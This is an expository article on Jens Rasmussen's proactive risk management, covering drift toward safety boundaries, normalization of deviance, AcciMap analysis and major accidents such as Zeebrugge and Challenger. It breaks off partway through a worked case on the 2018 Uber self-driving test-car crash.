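# Rasmussen's proactive risk management and its use in designing safe autonomous systems

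## Why well-defended systems still have major accidents

Proactive risk management is an approach to preventing major accidents in hazardous industries. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who became a safety researcher, developed it in the 1990s with Inge Svedung of the University of Karlstad in Sweden. Their book *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000), published by the Swedish Rescue Services Agency, gives the fullest account. The approach covers sudden accidents, such as a chemical release or a ferry capsizing, that happen when people lose control of a dangerous physical process. It does not cover slow harms, such as years of exposure to a toxic substance at work. Researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, other autonomous systems and the companies that build advanced AI.

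Major accidents still happen in hazardous plants and ships, even though these usually have defence in depth, meaning several protections in series, so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. If each of three protections fails on one occasion in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on only one occasion in a million. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on court reports about the chemical plants at Flixborough and Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. He argued that pressure to cut costs in a competitive environment had moved ordinary practice, step by step, toward an accident, and that coincidence did not explain what happened. His explanation fits a ferry company better than a Soviet state reactor, which had no competitors. Rasmussen had spent three decades on other explanations before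 he reached this one, and that earlier work explains much of his method.

### From reactor instruments to legislation

Rasmussen (1926–2018) wanted to become a biologist, but his father talked him into engineering because it paid well and offered secure jobs, as Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen recall in their memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. In 1956 he joined Risø, the research establishment of Denmark's Atomic Energy Commission (later a national laboratory). He headed Risø's Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987. One problem there was how far anyone could trust a reactor's instruments.

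In 1962 Rasmussen and a colleague, P. Timmermann, used probability models to show that safety systems with duplicate channels could be extremely reliable with the components then available, provided that repair policy and quality stayed within certain limits. In the example of the three protections, suppose that one has been left unrepaired and the crew has bypassed a second. The chance of total failure has then risen from one in a million to one in a hundred, while production continues exactly as before.

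Accident records then led the group to look beyond pure engineering. By 1969 its analyses of nuclear incidents pointed largely to human error and much less to technical faults in the safety systems, and operators often had trouble working out what was wrong during a disturbance. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, describes the resulting dilemma. Designers cannot foresee every rare combination of faults, and equipment to protect against very rare ones may cost too much, so a plant needs somebody who can improvise, but the ability to improvise also makes that person hard to predict. Rasmussen and a co-author called the human element "the imp of the system".

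Rasmussen's group asked control-room operators to think aloud while they made decisions. He used these records and accident reports to build a model that sorts behaviour into automatic skill, the use of familiar rules, and deliberate reasoning in new situations. The model had reached its mature form by 1983.

But operators work in conditions that other people prepare, so the group also studied managers. Management's commitment to safety turned out to be a major problem. Society tries to influence that commitment through regulation, so the group brought in legal experts too. Improvements based on a model of one part of a system often failed because people adapted to the change in ways nobody had predicted. Rasmussen concluded that the whole system, up to and including the legislature, required the control theory he had started from.

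### Six levels above one hazard

A socio-technical system is the people, organisations, rules and equipment that together run a hazardous process, an activity that does harm if people lose control of it. Rasmussen drew the system as a stack of levels with the hazardous process at the bottom. Rules and plans flow down the stack, and reports flow up.

| Level | What people there do | What they send down | What they send up |
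|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Weigh safety against employment and trade, in response to public opinion | Laws | – |
| Regulators and associations | Interpret the law for particular kinds of workplace and employee | Regulations | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Company | Fit the regulations to its own processes and equipment | Company policy | Incident reports |
| Management | Plan the work and supply resources for it | Plans | Operations reviews |
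| Staff | Carry out the plans | Actions | Logs and work reports |
| Work | Act directly on the hazardous process | – | Observations, data |

Legislators and senior managers control a hazardous process only indirectly, through laws and instructions. Each level below them has to add local detail before these can be carried out. Legislators and managers can learn whether the laws and instructions had an effect from the reports sent back up, provided those reports are good.

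Outside forces act on every level of the system. Governments face a shifting political climate, and companies face market conditions and financial pressure. New staff have different skills and schooling from their predecessors, and new technology changes the work itself. Rasmussen thought several of these forces had grown stronger in his time. Installations were getting larger, which made larger accidents possible. Information technology linked systems so tightly that one decision could have effects across the world, as computerised trading did in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987. Competition made managers focus on short-term finance and survival.

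The levels also change at different speeds. Technology at the working level changes fastest, management structures more slowly, and legislation slowest. Rasmussen estimated that regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. A rule drafted for current equipment may therefore fit badly by the time it takes effect.

Shipping shows how problems can arise between the levels. Rasmussen and Svedung mapped the conflicts behind accidents to supertankers and vehicle ferries. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition stopped insurers and national maritime administrations from acting as a check on shipowners. Owners also gained influence over the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, and together they kept legislators poorly informed. Shipyards relied on established practice while the technology was changing quickly.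 Captains had inadequate guidance and had to learn by doing. An inspector who examined only one of these bodies could easily have missed the problem, because much of it lay in the interactions between them.

Rasmussen thought academic research had the same blind spot. Political scientists and lawyers study the top of the stack, management researchers the middle, psychologists the operator and engineers the machinery. Above the bottom level, each discipline tends to generalise across industries with little regard to the hazard. Business schools teach management as a profession in itself, whether the manager runs a hospital or a bank. After a fire on the ferry *Scandinavian Star*, a marine safety official said on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were increasingly operating ships in place of shipping professionals. Rasmussen wanted studies that run vertically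 through the stack, from the law down to one kind of hazard.

### Why "human error" explains so little

Accident reviews often conclude that human error was a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. Rasmussen found the figure unsurprising, given how investigators arrive at it.

Their standard is usually a task description, a sequence of acts that leads to the goal. Engineers and instructors produce these sequences by task analysis. But almost any job lets a worker choose how and when to act while still meeting every objective. The analyst fills in these choices with whatever seems rational from outside. The analyst also tends to consider one task at a time, while the worker has several under way and must fit them around each other.

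People almost never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can stage a strike by obeying all of them. Even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are about as strict as anywhere, field studies repeatedly found that operators modified their instructions, and the changes looked quite rational given the workload and the time available. An investigator who looks for a violation after an accident will therefore find one, but whoever committed it was probably doing what everyone in that job did.

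The Zeebrugge case illustrates what such a finding leaves out. Different people managed the ferry's design, cargo, passengers, harbour berths and sailing schedule, and each was trying to be cost-effective in their own area. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers made the ship less stable. The layout of the berths, time pressure and the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route changed how the crew docked and worked. None of the people involved could see the whole situation during an ordinary working day, and a single act was eventually enough to trigger the accident. Rasmussen argued that without that act, some other normal variation in somebody's behaviour would very likely have triggered it later. No accident report can prove this claim, but it is more convincing when more of the protections had already been lost.

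Tracing causes backwards also has no natural stopping point, so where an analyst stops depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to punish can stop at the person nearest the event, while someone who wants a safer ship has reason to continue to whoever set the schedule. An act counts as an error only against some standard, which the analyst often supplies afterwards. Le Coze (2015), in *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy*, highlights Rasmussen's notion of error as an "unsuccessful experiment with unacceptable consequences". People find good ways of working by trying things out, and usually nobody has reason to call the attempts errors.

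Rasmussen chaired an OECD expert group on human error analysis in nuclear installations from 1979 to 1981, according to Andersen's *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*. The group produced a classification of errors, but reliable error rates remained scarce. This was partly because calculating a rate requires counting the opportunities for error, which researchers had difficulty even defining. In a later article on whether the concept of human error is useful for designing safe systems, Rasmussen wrote that databases of human error still did not exist, despite considerable spending on the research. He did see a use for task analysis where the technical system controls behaviour very tightly, as in routine maintenance of a process plant's protections.

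### The shell and the missile

If instructions cannot settle behaviour in advance, safety needs some other form of control. Rasmussen and Svedung explain the choice with two weapons.

Before firing an artillery shell, a gunner has to estimate the distance, calculate the shell's path from its initial speed, predict where a moving target will be when the shell lands, and correct for wind and rain. Any unpredicted change after the shot makes the shell miss. This is called open-loop control. Detailed rules and procedures are also open-loop, because they work only for disturbances that the planner predicted and built into the plan.

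A target-seeking missile uses a sensor, such as radar or a heat detector, to measure where the target is. It compares that with its own course and adjusts, repeating the process until it arrives. This is closed-loop control, which measures the actual state, compares it with the desired state and corrects the difference. The planner only has to specify the target and know that the missile has enough range, speed and manoeuvrability to reach it. Nobody needs to forecast the wind, provided the missile can correct for it.

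In safety, the target is operation within safe limits, and people at every level steer towards it. This is why Rasmussen and Svedung call people "a very important safety resource, not only an error source". The flexibility that earned the operator the label "imp" in the 1970s also allows an organisation to correct itself when conditions change.

Feedback fails if the measurement is poor, and the number of past accidents is a very poor measure of safety when disasters are rare, because a plant can run for years without one while its protections decay. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore want managers to monitor the margin, which is the distance between how a system operates now and the boundary beyond which nobody can do the work safely. They still value accident investigation, but on a slower cycle, because analysts use its findings to correct the models that they use to predict where the boundary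 lies.

Comparing a company to a missile understates how hard the company is to control, because a missile has only one guidance system and one target. A company has many people making decisions, most of them occupied with production, and the safe limit for one depends on what the others have done. For example, how much cargo a ship's captain can safely load depends on how much equipment the shipyard has added, which the captain may not know.

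### What "proactive" means

Rasmussen and Svedung define a proactive strategy as one that identifies the boundaries of safe performance, makes them visible to decision-makers, and counteracts the pressures that push decision-makers toward those boundaries. They contrast this with the older strategy of trying to remove the causes of human error.

The first step in proactive risk management is to keep a system inside its design envelope, even during a financial crisis. The envelope is the set of operating conditions under which the designers' safety analysis holds. This step is more modest than searching for failures that nobody has thought of, but Rasmussen and his colleagues judged that it would have prevented several of the major accidents of their time. They also thought it realistic because the necessary information already exists within the industry, although often only implicitly in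 standards and customary practice, or where the responsible managers do not see it. The approach works only if someone has defined the envelope's boundaries adequately. Predictive risk analysis can do this for a nuclear or chemical plant with well-understood physics, but in 1997 Rasmussen still called it a research issue for less structured work.

Analysts first study past accidents to find out whose decisions shaped the hazard, and arrange those decisions by level in a diagram called an AcciMap. They then establish which part of the work each decision-maker controls and how the decision-makers communicate. After that, they ask whether each one knows the objectives, can see the actual state of the system and its boundaries, has the competence to act, thinks about risk during everyday business, and will pay for safety when money is short.

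## How safety erodes under cost and workload pressure

Proactive risk management is based on the claim that working practice migrates, or gradually moves, toward the point where people can no longer work safely. If practice does not migrate, there is little reason to spend money watching for it. Rasmussen set out the claim in a diagram in 1997, and much of the later work on the subject starts from that diagram.

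### Three boundaries and two gradients

Each point on the diagram stands for one way of doing the same work. Three boundaries enclose the usable area. Beyond the boundary to economic failure, the work costs more than the company can afford. Beyond the boundary to unacceptable workload, it takes more effort than the staff can give. Beyond the boundary of acceptable performance, nobody can do it safely.

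People inside the area keep trying out different ways of working. A crew may start one job before finishing another, or skip a check on a busy day. Rasmussen compared these small local variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, the variations would not move the work in any particular direction.

Shortcuts that save money or effort are likely to last, because managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Rasmussen called these pressures gradients because, like a slope, they push steadily in one direction. The cost gradient pushes work away from economic failure and the effort gradient pushes it away from overload. In the diagram, they combine to push work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Managers see a loss in the monthly accounts and staff feel tired at the end of a shift, but people may feel no effect from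 a shrinking safety margin.

Safety campaigns push against cost and workload pressure, and Rasmussen drew them as a "counter gradient". He also drew a line inside the boundary of acceptable performance to mark where people believe that boundary lies. The gap between the perceived boundary and the actual one is the error margin, which gives people room to cross the perceived boundary and come back. An accident may follow when work crosses the actual boundary and cannot return.

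In this model, only one of the three boundaries, that of acceptable performance, leads to accidents when crossed. The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* contrasts this with the work of safety researcher David Woods, who describes an envelope like that of an aircraft, with a minimum speed, a maximum speed and a maximum altitude. Crossing any edge of that envelope can cause an accident. Overwork is hard to place in Rasmussen's model, because an exhausted crew is dangerous, yet the model gives workload and acceptable performance separate boundaries. One possible explanation is that fatigue moves the boundary of acceptable performance inward, so that a practice that was safe for a rested crew becomes unsafe.

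### A toy example of drift

The diagram has no units, so the numbers in this example are invented. A company starts 40 units from the boundary of acceptable performance, and cost and effort pressures move it 0.5 units closer each week, so it reaches the boundary after 80 weeks. The table shows the effect of some possible measures.

| Measure | Weeks until the company reaches the boundary |
|---|---|
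| None | 80 |
| A campaign that cancels 0.4 units of drift a week for the first 20 weeks | 96 |
| The same campaign, continued for good | 400 |
| A margin of 60 units at the start, with the same drift | 120 |

The 20-week campaign looks successful while it lasts, because the company drifts only 2 units instead of 10. Afterwards the pressures are as strong as before, and the company drifts the other 8 units in 16 weeks. Rasmussen made the same point when he wrote that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because it works only as long as it keeps up a continuous pressure against the demands of the work.

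If the weekly movement also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 2 units, companies under identical pressure reach the boundary at different times. For a starting margin *a*, weekly drift *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, with the movement treated as continuous, the average time to the boundary is still *a*/*μ*, or 80 weeks. The variance of that time is *aσ*²/*μ*³, which gives a standard deviation of about 36 weeks. One company in ten would reach the boundary before week 42, and one in ten would take longer than 127 weeks. About a fifth would reach it within the first year, and another fifth would still be short of it after two years.

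Variation also makes drift hard to spot. Over 16 weeks the expected movement is 8 units, and the standard deviation of the random part is also 8 units. Managers usually can't measure the company's position exactly, and even one who could might therefore attribute four months of drift to chance.

### How defence in depth hides the movement

Defence in depth makes migration hard to notice, because somebody can drop one protection, save some time or money, and see work carry on as usual. Rasmussen concluded that such protections are likely to decay systematically wherever pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates.

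The Zeebrugge accident is his main example. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin.

The ferry should have been safe even with one crewman asleep. An officer was supposed to make sure that the doors were closed, but he was also due on the bridge at sailing time. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company's standing orders required him to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem. Captains had asked for an indicator light on the bridge, but managers had refused. The ship was also low at the bow. It usually sailed to Calais, where the berth suited it, but at Zeebrugge the crew had pumped in ballast water to bring its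 upper vehicle deck within reach of the ramp.

Sailing without a positive report that the doors were closed worked well on almost every trip. It saved a few minutes, and the doors were closed anyway as long as the crewman woke up. Some of the same company's ferries had previously left port with their doors open and had not capsized. The safety of the practice depended on the ballast, load and speed, all of which other people helped determine, but a captain who judged it by its results would have thought it safe.

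Zeebrugge supports Rasmussen's point about hidden protections better than his idea of gradual migration. Some of the changes built up over time, such as the habit of taking silence to mean that all was well. But the mismatch between ship and ramp arose all at once, when managers moved the ferry to a different route. Rasmussen's chart of the accident shows how the decisions combined, but not how fast each practice had changed or whether they had all been moving in the same direction.

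### Why people may use up a wider margin

Designers can respond to migration by moving the boundary further away with better equipment, but Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use up much of the extra room. In one of his examples, a captain with radar can detect other ships in fog, and may therefore keep up speed where a captain without it would slow down. In another, a driver who trusts anti-lock brakes can follow the car in front more closely. Rasmussen cited studies that had found this kind of compensation after the introduction of anti-lock brakes and after towns built separate bicycle paths.

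Gerald Wilde, a psychologist, called the effect risk homeostasis, meaning that people adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk roughly constant. Another researcher, Taylor, thought that drivers were regulating their own arousal, and sped up when the road became too dull. Rasmussen preferred the simpler explanation that people feel how the car or machine responds and keep adjusting until they are close to losing control, without calculating risk as they drive or work.

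His explanation implies that designers should consider how suddenly people lose control at the boundary, as well as how far away it is. For example, a new braking system might let a driver corner faster before the car skids, but make the skid more sudden. A driver who adapts by cornering faster, until the car is as close to the limit as before, then has less chance of recovering. Rasmussen warned that such an "improvement" could reduce safety. He thought a more promising approach was to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. This might also be more efficient, since people can safely work close to a boundary they know. A large margin that nobody understands is likely to shrink under pressure.

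The last row of the table holds only if nobody adapts to the wider margin. If the company responds by cutting corners 50% faster, at 0.75 units a week, it uses up the 60 units in 80 weeks, no later than it would have used up the original margin.

People do not always compensate fully for a safety improvement. Rasmussen credited ordinary safety work with a high level of industrial safety and with preventing many small and medium-sized accidents, which could not have happened if people had fully offset every improvement by taking more risks. Compensation should be strongest where people can feel the improvement while they work, as a driver feels the brakes, and weak where they cannot, as with a stronger fuel tank. There is less evidence from industry than from roads. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found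 several papers arguing that staff treat a new safety barrier as the solution to a problem, when its designers meant it as a backup, and then feel free to skip older precautions.

### A hospital with no spare beds

Rasmussen and Richard Cook, an American anaesthetist and safety researcher, later applied the model to hospitals working at full capacity in *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005). The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable as long as it contains both water and steam, but when it "goes solid", its behaviour changes abruptly and operators find it hard to control.

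One of their cases took place in a large American hospital. Towards the end of a routine operation on patient A, a nurse called the recovery room and learned that it had no free place. Patient B was still there because intensive care had no bed. Patient C had that bed and was well enough for an ordinary ward, but patient D was still in the ward bed, ready to go home and waiting for a relative who was late with transport. The bed shortage lasted about five weeks, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds.

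In another case, a team had already anaesthetised a patient when it learned that no intensive-care bed would be available after the operation, because the patient due to leave that bed had got worse. The team cancelled the operation. Staff used to wait until a bed was free before starting, but it had become routine to start in the expectation that one would become free.

Spare beds had acted as a buffer between departments until modern management removed them as waste. This saved money because the hospital spread its fixed costs over more patients. But staff then began to protect themselves. Some exaggerated how ill their patients were to get more nurses. Others kept a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone else, which made the shortage worse.

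Cook and Rasmussen added to the 1997 model the idea of marginal creep, in which the perceived boundary itself moves. An organisation goes a little beyond its accepted limit, no accident follows, and after a while people treat the new position as normal. A painful and well-publicised accident usually pulls the limit back in one step, but it creeps out again during a long quiet period. Polet, Vanderhaegen and Amalberti had already named the practices that develop just beyond the accepted limit "border-line tolerated conditions of use". These are departures from the official procedure that bring an immediate benefit and that managers knowingly tolerate, such as removing a guard that slows a machine down.

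The other addition is that larger random movements can make an organisation much more dangerous even if it is no closer to the boundary on average. A system can operate close to the boundary for a long time if it moves only in small steps. A hospital that has gone solid moves in large steps, because a small delay in one department now affects all the others. In the toy example, doubling the weekly variation from 2 units to 4 leaves the average time to the boundary at 80 weeks, but raises the chance of reaching it within the first six months from under 1% to about 15%.

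Cook and Rasmussen based all this on cases that clinicians had described to them. They did not measure any hospital's distance from the boundary, and they wrote that little or no research was under way to measure it.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a 2017 conference paper with a later version in 2021, simulated this erosion using system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that build up over time and feed back on each other. Marginal creep creates one such feedback loop. A quiet period loosens the accepted limit, practice moves outward, and if nothing goes wrong the limit loosens again. A regulator can become part of a similar loop, because when failures are rare it is more willing to trust the operator and accept cuts in protection. In the simulations, pressure for better performance made the accepted limit drift until the organisation was running a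 very high risk of catastrophic failure. This pattern appeared in a variety of scenarios and matched what Rasmussen and others had described. The match is only weak support for the theory, because the modellers had built Rasmussen's assumptions into the equations. The simulations do show that those assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, even if nobody in the organisation is reckless.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

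The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a related idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings, which were supposed to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed.

According to Sedlar and colleagues, engineers had known about the weakness for years and had found erosion of the main O-rings after 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten. NASA classed the seals as a component whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle. This should have stopped launches until the problem was solved, but managers repeatedly waived the restriction because earlier flights had returned safely. On the evening before the launch, with a forecast of about −1 °C, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the seals might not work in the cold, but they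 had too little test data below 12 °C to prove it. One manager later explained that "there was no significant difference in risk from previous launches".

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. When people depart from a standard, or observe something that departs from it, and no harm follows, they gradually come to regard the departure as acceptable, and the next one starts from there. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that Vaughan rejected an older explanation, in which managers knowingly trade lives for money. The people who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe. Engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe.

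NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam made a hole in the wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and a few months before the accident NASA had downgraded the problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon and colleagues, who plotted the anomalies NASA reported over the whole programme and found that the number fell in the years before each disaster. Dillon and colleagues thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems, not that engineers had solved them.

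Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, extends Rasmussen's idea of migration to the whole organisation, including its managers and regulators, and calls this "drift into failure". Scarcity and competition influence a long series of small decisions, each of which looks reasonable compared with the one before. In *Drifting into failure*, Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013) connect this with an older theory that a disaster has an incubation period, when risk grows without anyone recognising it.

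Vaughan's concept is mainly about judgement, while Dekker's is mainly about how a system changes over time. At NASA the seals had been eroding for five years, and the biggest change was in how people interpreted the erosion. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, is closer to Dekker's description because the machine itself changed step by step. Boeing chose to modify an old aircraft because a new design would have taken longer and cost more. It added software to push the nose down in certain rare situations. As Barkett and colleagues describe, Boeing then gave the software more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

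The distinction affects the remedy. Outsiders reading NASA's flight records would probably have been alarmed at once, because they were not used to the erosion. An outsider reviewing one of Boeing's changes in isolation might well have approved it, and would have needed to compare the final design with the original to see the problem.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from organisations that had accidents. Investigators work backwards from the accident, which makes it easy to find a path toward it. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record of normalization exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict.

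The toy example shows how misleading such a record can be. Suppose 1,000 companies all start 40 units from the boundary. Fifty of them drift toward it at 0.5 units a week, and the other 950 vary at random with no drift. Within two years, about 40 of the drifting companies reach the boundary, and so do about 47 of the others. An investigator who studied these 87 accidents would find movement toward the boundary in every case, because no company can reach it otherwise. Yet more than half of the accidents would have happened without steady pressure. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever researchers study only accidents.

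To correct for it, one would need to know how many organisations drift and never have an accident, and nobody appears to have counted. There are reasons to think the number is large. In his notes on a lecture in which Cook discussed Rasmussen's model, the software engineer Marc Brooker (2014) reported that it is surprising how few accidents there are. Operators in oil and gas often take shortcuts that help the company meet its targets, and these rarely lead to a serious incident.

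The systematic review by Sedlar and colleagues is the broadest survey of the evidence. In February 2021 they searched four databases for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk. They found 147, and kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. Healthcare supplied 14 of these, and the rest covered fields such as oil and gas, rail, aviation and nuclear power. Seven themes recurred:

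- people becoming used to risk
- pressure to produce
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- the absence of bad consequences
- the quality of the response to early warnings

Production pressure was among the most common factors. On some Australian railway journeys, for example, drivers routinely passed one cautionary signal after another without reaching a clear one, so the warnings lost much of their meaning. Some clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before the end of an operation to free the theatre sooner. Eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries discussed people becoming used to risk, but only three of the 14 healthcare papers did. In healthcare, a shortcut may be an attempt to spare a patient pain or to treat more people, so the choice between production and safety is less clear.

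The review by Sedlar and colleagues is a good guide to what researchers mean by normalization, but it provides little evidence of how common the process is or how often it ends badly. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate its findings when they cite it as consistent evidence that these dynamics occur in every sector it examined. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that already used the concept, so they were bound to find it in each industry. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles with no new data, and many of the others examined accidents or legal claims after the event. The reviewers did not grade the studies for quality, because the usual tools do not suit conceptual papers and case studies. None of the listed studies compared organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

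*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) raises a different objection. Investigators need a starting point to say that somebody drifted, and they usually choose a rule that they take to be the rational and efficient way to work. If the rule was poor, moving away from it may have been an improvement. Rasmussen could answer this in principle, because he measured distance from the actual boundary of safe work and had little faith in rulebooks as a standard. In practice, the boundary is often unknown, and investigators use the rules instead.

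Defenders of the model can fairly answer the charge that drift is invented in hindsight, because engineers documented the eroded O-rings before the accident. But such warning signs were hard to use, because the seals had eroded on 14 earlier flights without causing a disaster.

Some researchers have tried to observe drift as it happens. For a 2021 master's thesis at Lund University, Schaap interviewed staff who were directly involved in changes to a process. The thesis plotted the main changes in order on Rasmussen's map and joined the points into a line, which indicated which way the process was moving. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a 2024 paper on healthcare, proposes listening to patients, who may notice a decline in standards that staff have stopped seeing. Both approaches can produce a record before anyone knows the outcome, but they rely on people's impressions of where the boundary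 is. Plotting a line on the map also cannot confirm that the process is moving toward a real danger.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a more objective test of whether an organisation that relaxes a rule has drifted or has learned that the rule was unnecessary. Its revisions should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and its competitors' moves if it is drifting. They devised the test for the safety policies of AI companies, but it would work for any organisation that publishes its rules.

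In its loosest form, Rasmussen's model cannot be refuted. An accident counts as evidence that the organisation had migrated to the boundary, and a record without accidents can always mean that it has not reached the boundary yet. Cook and Rasmussen came close to admitting this when they wrote that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the boundary lies. If the boundary can be located only by an accident, saying that the organisation had reached it does not explain the accident.

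Researchers can test the model if they measure the protections themselves instead of trying to predict accidents. If cost pressure causes migration, plants that have just had their budgets cut should skip more maintenance and bypass more alarms than similar plants that have not. Protections that can fail unnoticed should decay faster than those whose failure stops production. When a safety campaign ends, the old shortcuts should return. A study that followed enough plants for several years and found none of these effects would be strong evidence against the model, even if several of the plants had accidents.

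## Mapping the decisions behind an accident, worked on the 2018 Uber test-car death

A company that wants to keep its protections working has to know whose decisions affect them. To find out, Rasmussen and Svedung draw a series of diagrams, including the AcciMap. The last diagram shows who helps control the hazard and what they tell each other. Analysts use it to decide whom to interview about their ordinary work and what to ask.

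### The steps in order

Each step uses the results of the one before it. Rasmussen and Svedung describe what each diagram contains but give no formal test for when it is finished, so the tests in the last column are suggestions based on the purpose of each step.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose accidents | Reports from one industry | A small set of representative cases | Each main way of losing control of the hazard has at least one case |
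| Draw a cause-consequence chart | The events in those cases | The routes into and out of one critical event | Every case follows some route through the chart |
| Draw an AcciMap for each accident | The chart and the accident report | The decisions at every level that shaped the accident | Every event leads up to a decision, or to a condition that nobody could have changed |
| Merge the AcciMaps | All the maps with the same critical event | A generic AcciMap of the normal activity | Another accident adds no new decision-makers |
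| Extract the ActorMap | The generic AcciMap | The people and bodies involved, by level | Every decision has an owner |
| Add information flows to make the InfoMap | The ActorMap and interviews | Objectives flowing down, reports flowing up | The people at both ends of each flow confirm it |

A cause-consequence chart centres on a critical event, the moment when people lose control of the hazard. It traces the possible causes that lead to the event and the possible outcomes that follow. In one of Rasmussen and Svedung's examples, a drill catches a worker's clothing because the clothing is loose, the drill is turning and the worker moves against it. The chart then branches at yes-or-no questions. If the clothing tears, the worker escapes with shock and bruises. If it holds, the worker's life depends on whether somebody stops the drill in time, which depends on details such as where the safety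 switch is and whether a colleague is close by.

Such charts work well for a nuclear power plant, where the equipment stays much the same for years, but less well for a ferry, because the people who load, schedule and manage it keep changing the conditions in which an accident could happen. An AcciMap therefore keeps the chart's chain of events and adds the decisions that shaped it. Its six levels resemble those of the socio-technical system, but the bottom level covers the equipment and surroundings, the next covers the physical events and the actions of people at the scene, and local government shares a level with company management.

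### Which decisions belong on the map

A decision belongs on an AcciMap if a different decision could have changed the outcome, even if nobody broke a rule. Rasmussen and Svedung chose this test because they draw the map to improve the system, and an analyst who looked only for mistakes would miss most of the people who could prevent the next accident.

They also wrote that they aimed for a representative picture of what could be improved, not a truthful representation of the facts. This gives the analyst a reason to leave things out, and a special symbol marks a condition the analyst has decided not to trace further. The analyst still cannot rely on guesswork, because changing a decision that had no effect will not prevent anything.

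### Merging two Swedish truck accidents

On 18 January 1994, a truck and trailer were carrying 30 tonnes of diesel oil along a narrow, winding road in southern Sweden. It had been snowing heavily for an hour and a half when the driver found another truck blocking the way. The trailer slid into the ditch, tipped over and hit a boulder, which broke open three of the tank's four sections. About 15 cubic metres of oil ran out beside a stream that supplied drinking water to a municipality of 28,000 people. Rescue crews caught most of the oil, but some reached the water intake four days later, and the municipality had to use another source for two months.

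Rasmussen and Svedung's AcciMap of the spill has the snow and the boulder near the bottom. The tank's design, the haulier's schedule and road maintenance planning are further up, and budgets and regulations are above those. The danger was well known, and the regional government had called for prompt safety measures on that stretch of road only the month before.

Another of their cases took place near Köping in December 1988. A tank truck carrying 28 tonnes of sodium chlorate, a chemical that feeds fires, skidded across an icy highway when the traffic ahead braked. A second truck hit it. The chemical mixed with diesel and exploded, killing the driver of the second truck.

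The maps of these two cases both include a slippery road, drivers going too fast to stop, and a tank too weak for the impact. The road's design was a problem only in 1994, since the highway at Köping was 14 metres wide and of an adequate standard. A merged map still includes road planning because it mattered in one of the cases.

The merged map also needs more general labels. Rasmussen and Svedung's generic AcciMap for dangerous goods labels a boulder "traffic obstacle" and snowfall "weather". The critical event is loss of control of the cargo, which covers both a leak and an explosion. They based the lower part of the map on how such transport normally works, so it also contains activities missing from both accident maps, such as the sender's choice of haulier and inspections by police and customs. A hazard released in a different way, such as a fire in storage, may need its own generic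 map.

The ActorMap they extracted has seven government ministries at the top. Lower down are the companies that make the packaging, build the vehicles, run the terminals and maintain the roads. This map is too broad for planning interviews, so they drew a more detailed one for a single distribution warehouse and added the flows of information to make an InfoMap. They labelled the flows as orders, invoices, goods requests and transport documents. An analyst looking at the InfoMap would want to find out how a manager learns that the loading crew has started taking shortcuts.

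### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving software in modified Volvo XC90s on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

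| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept its speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
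| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
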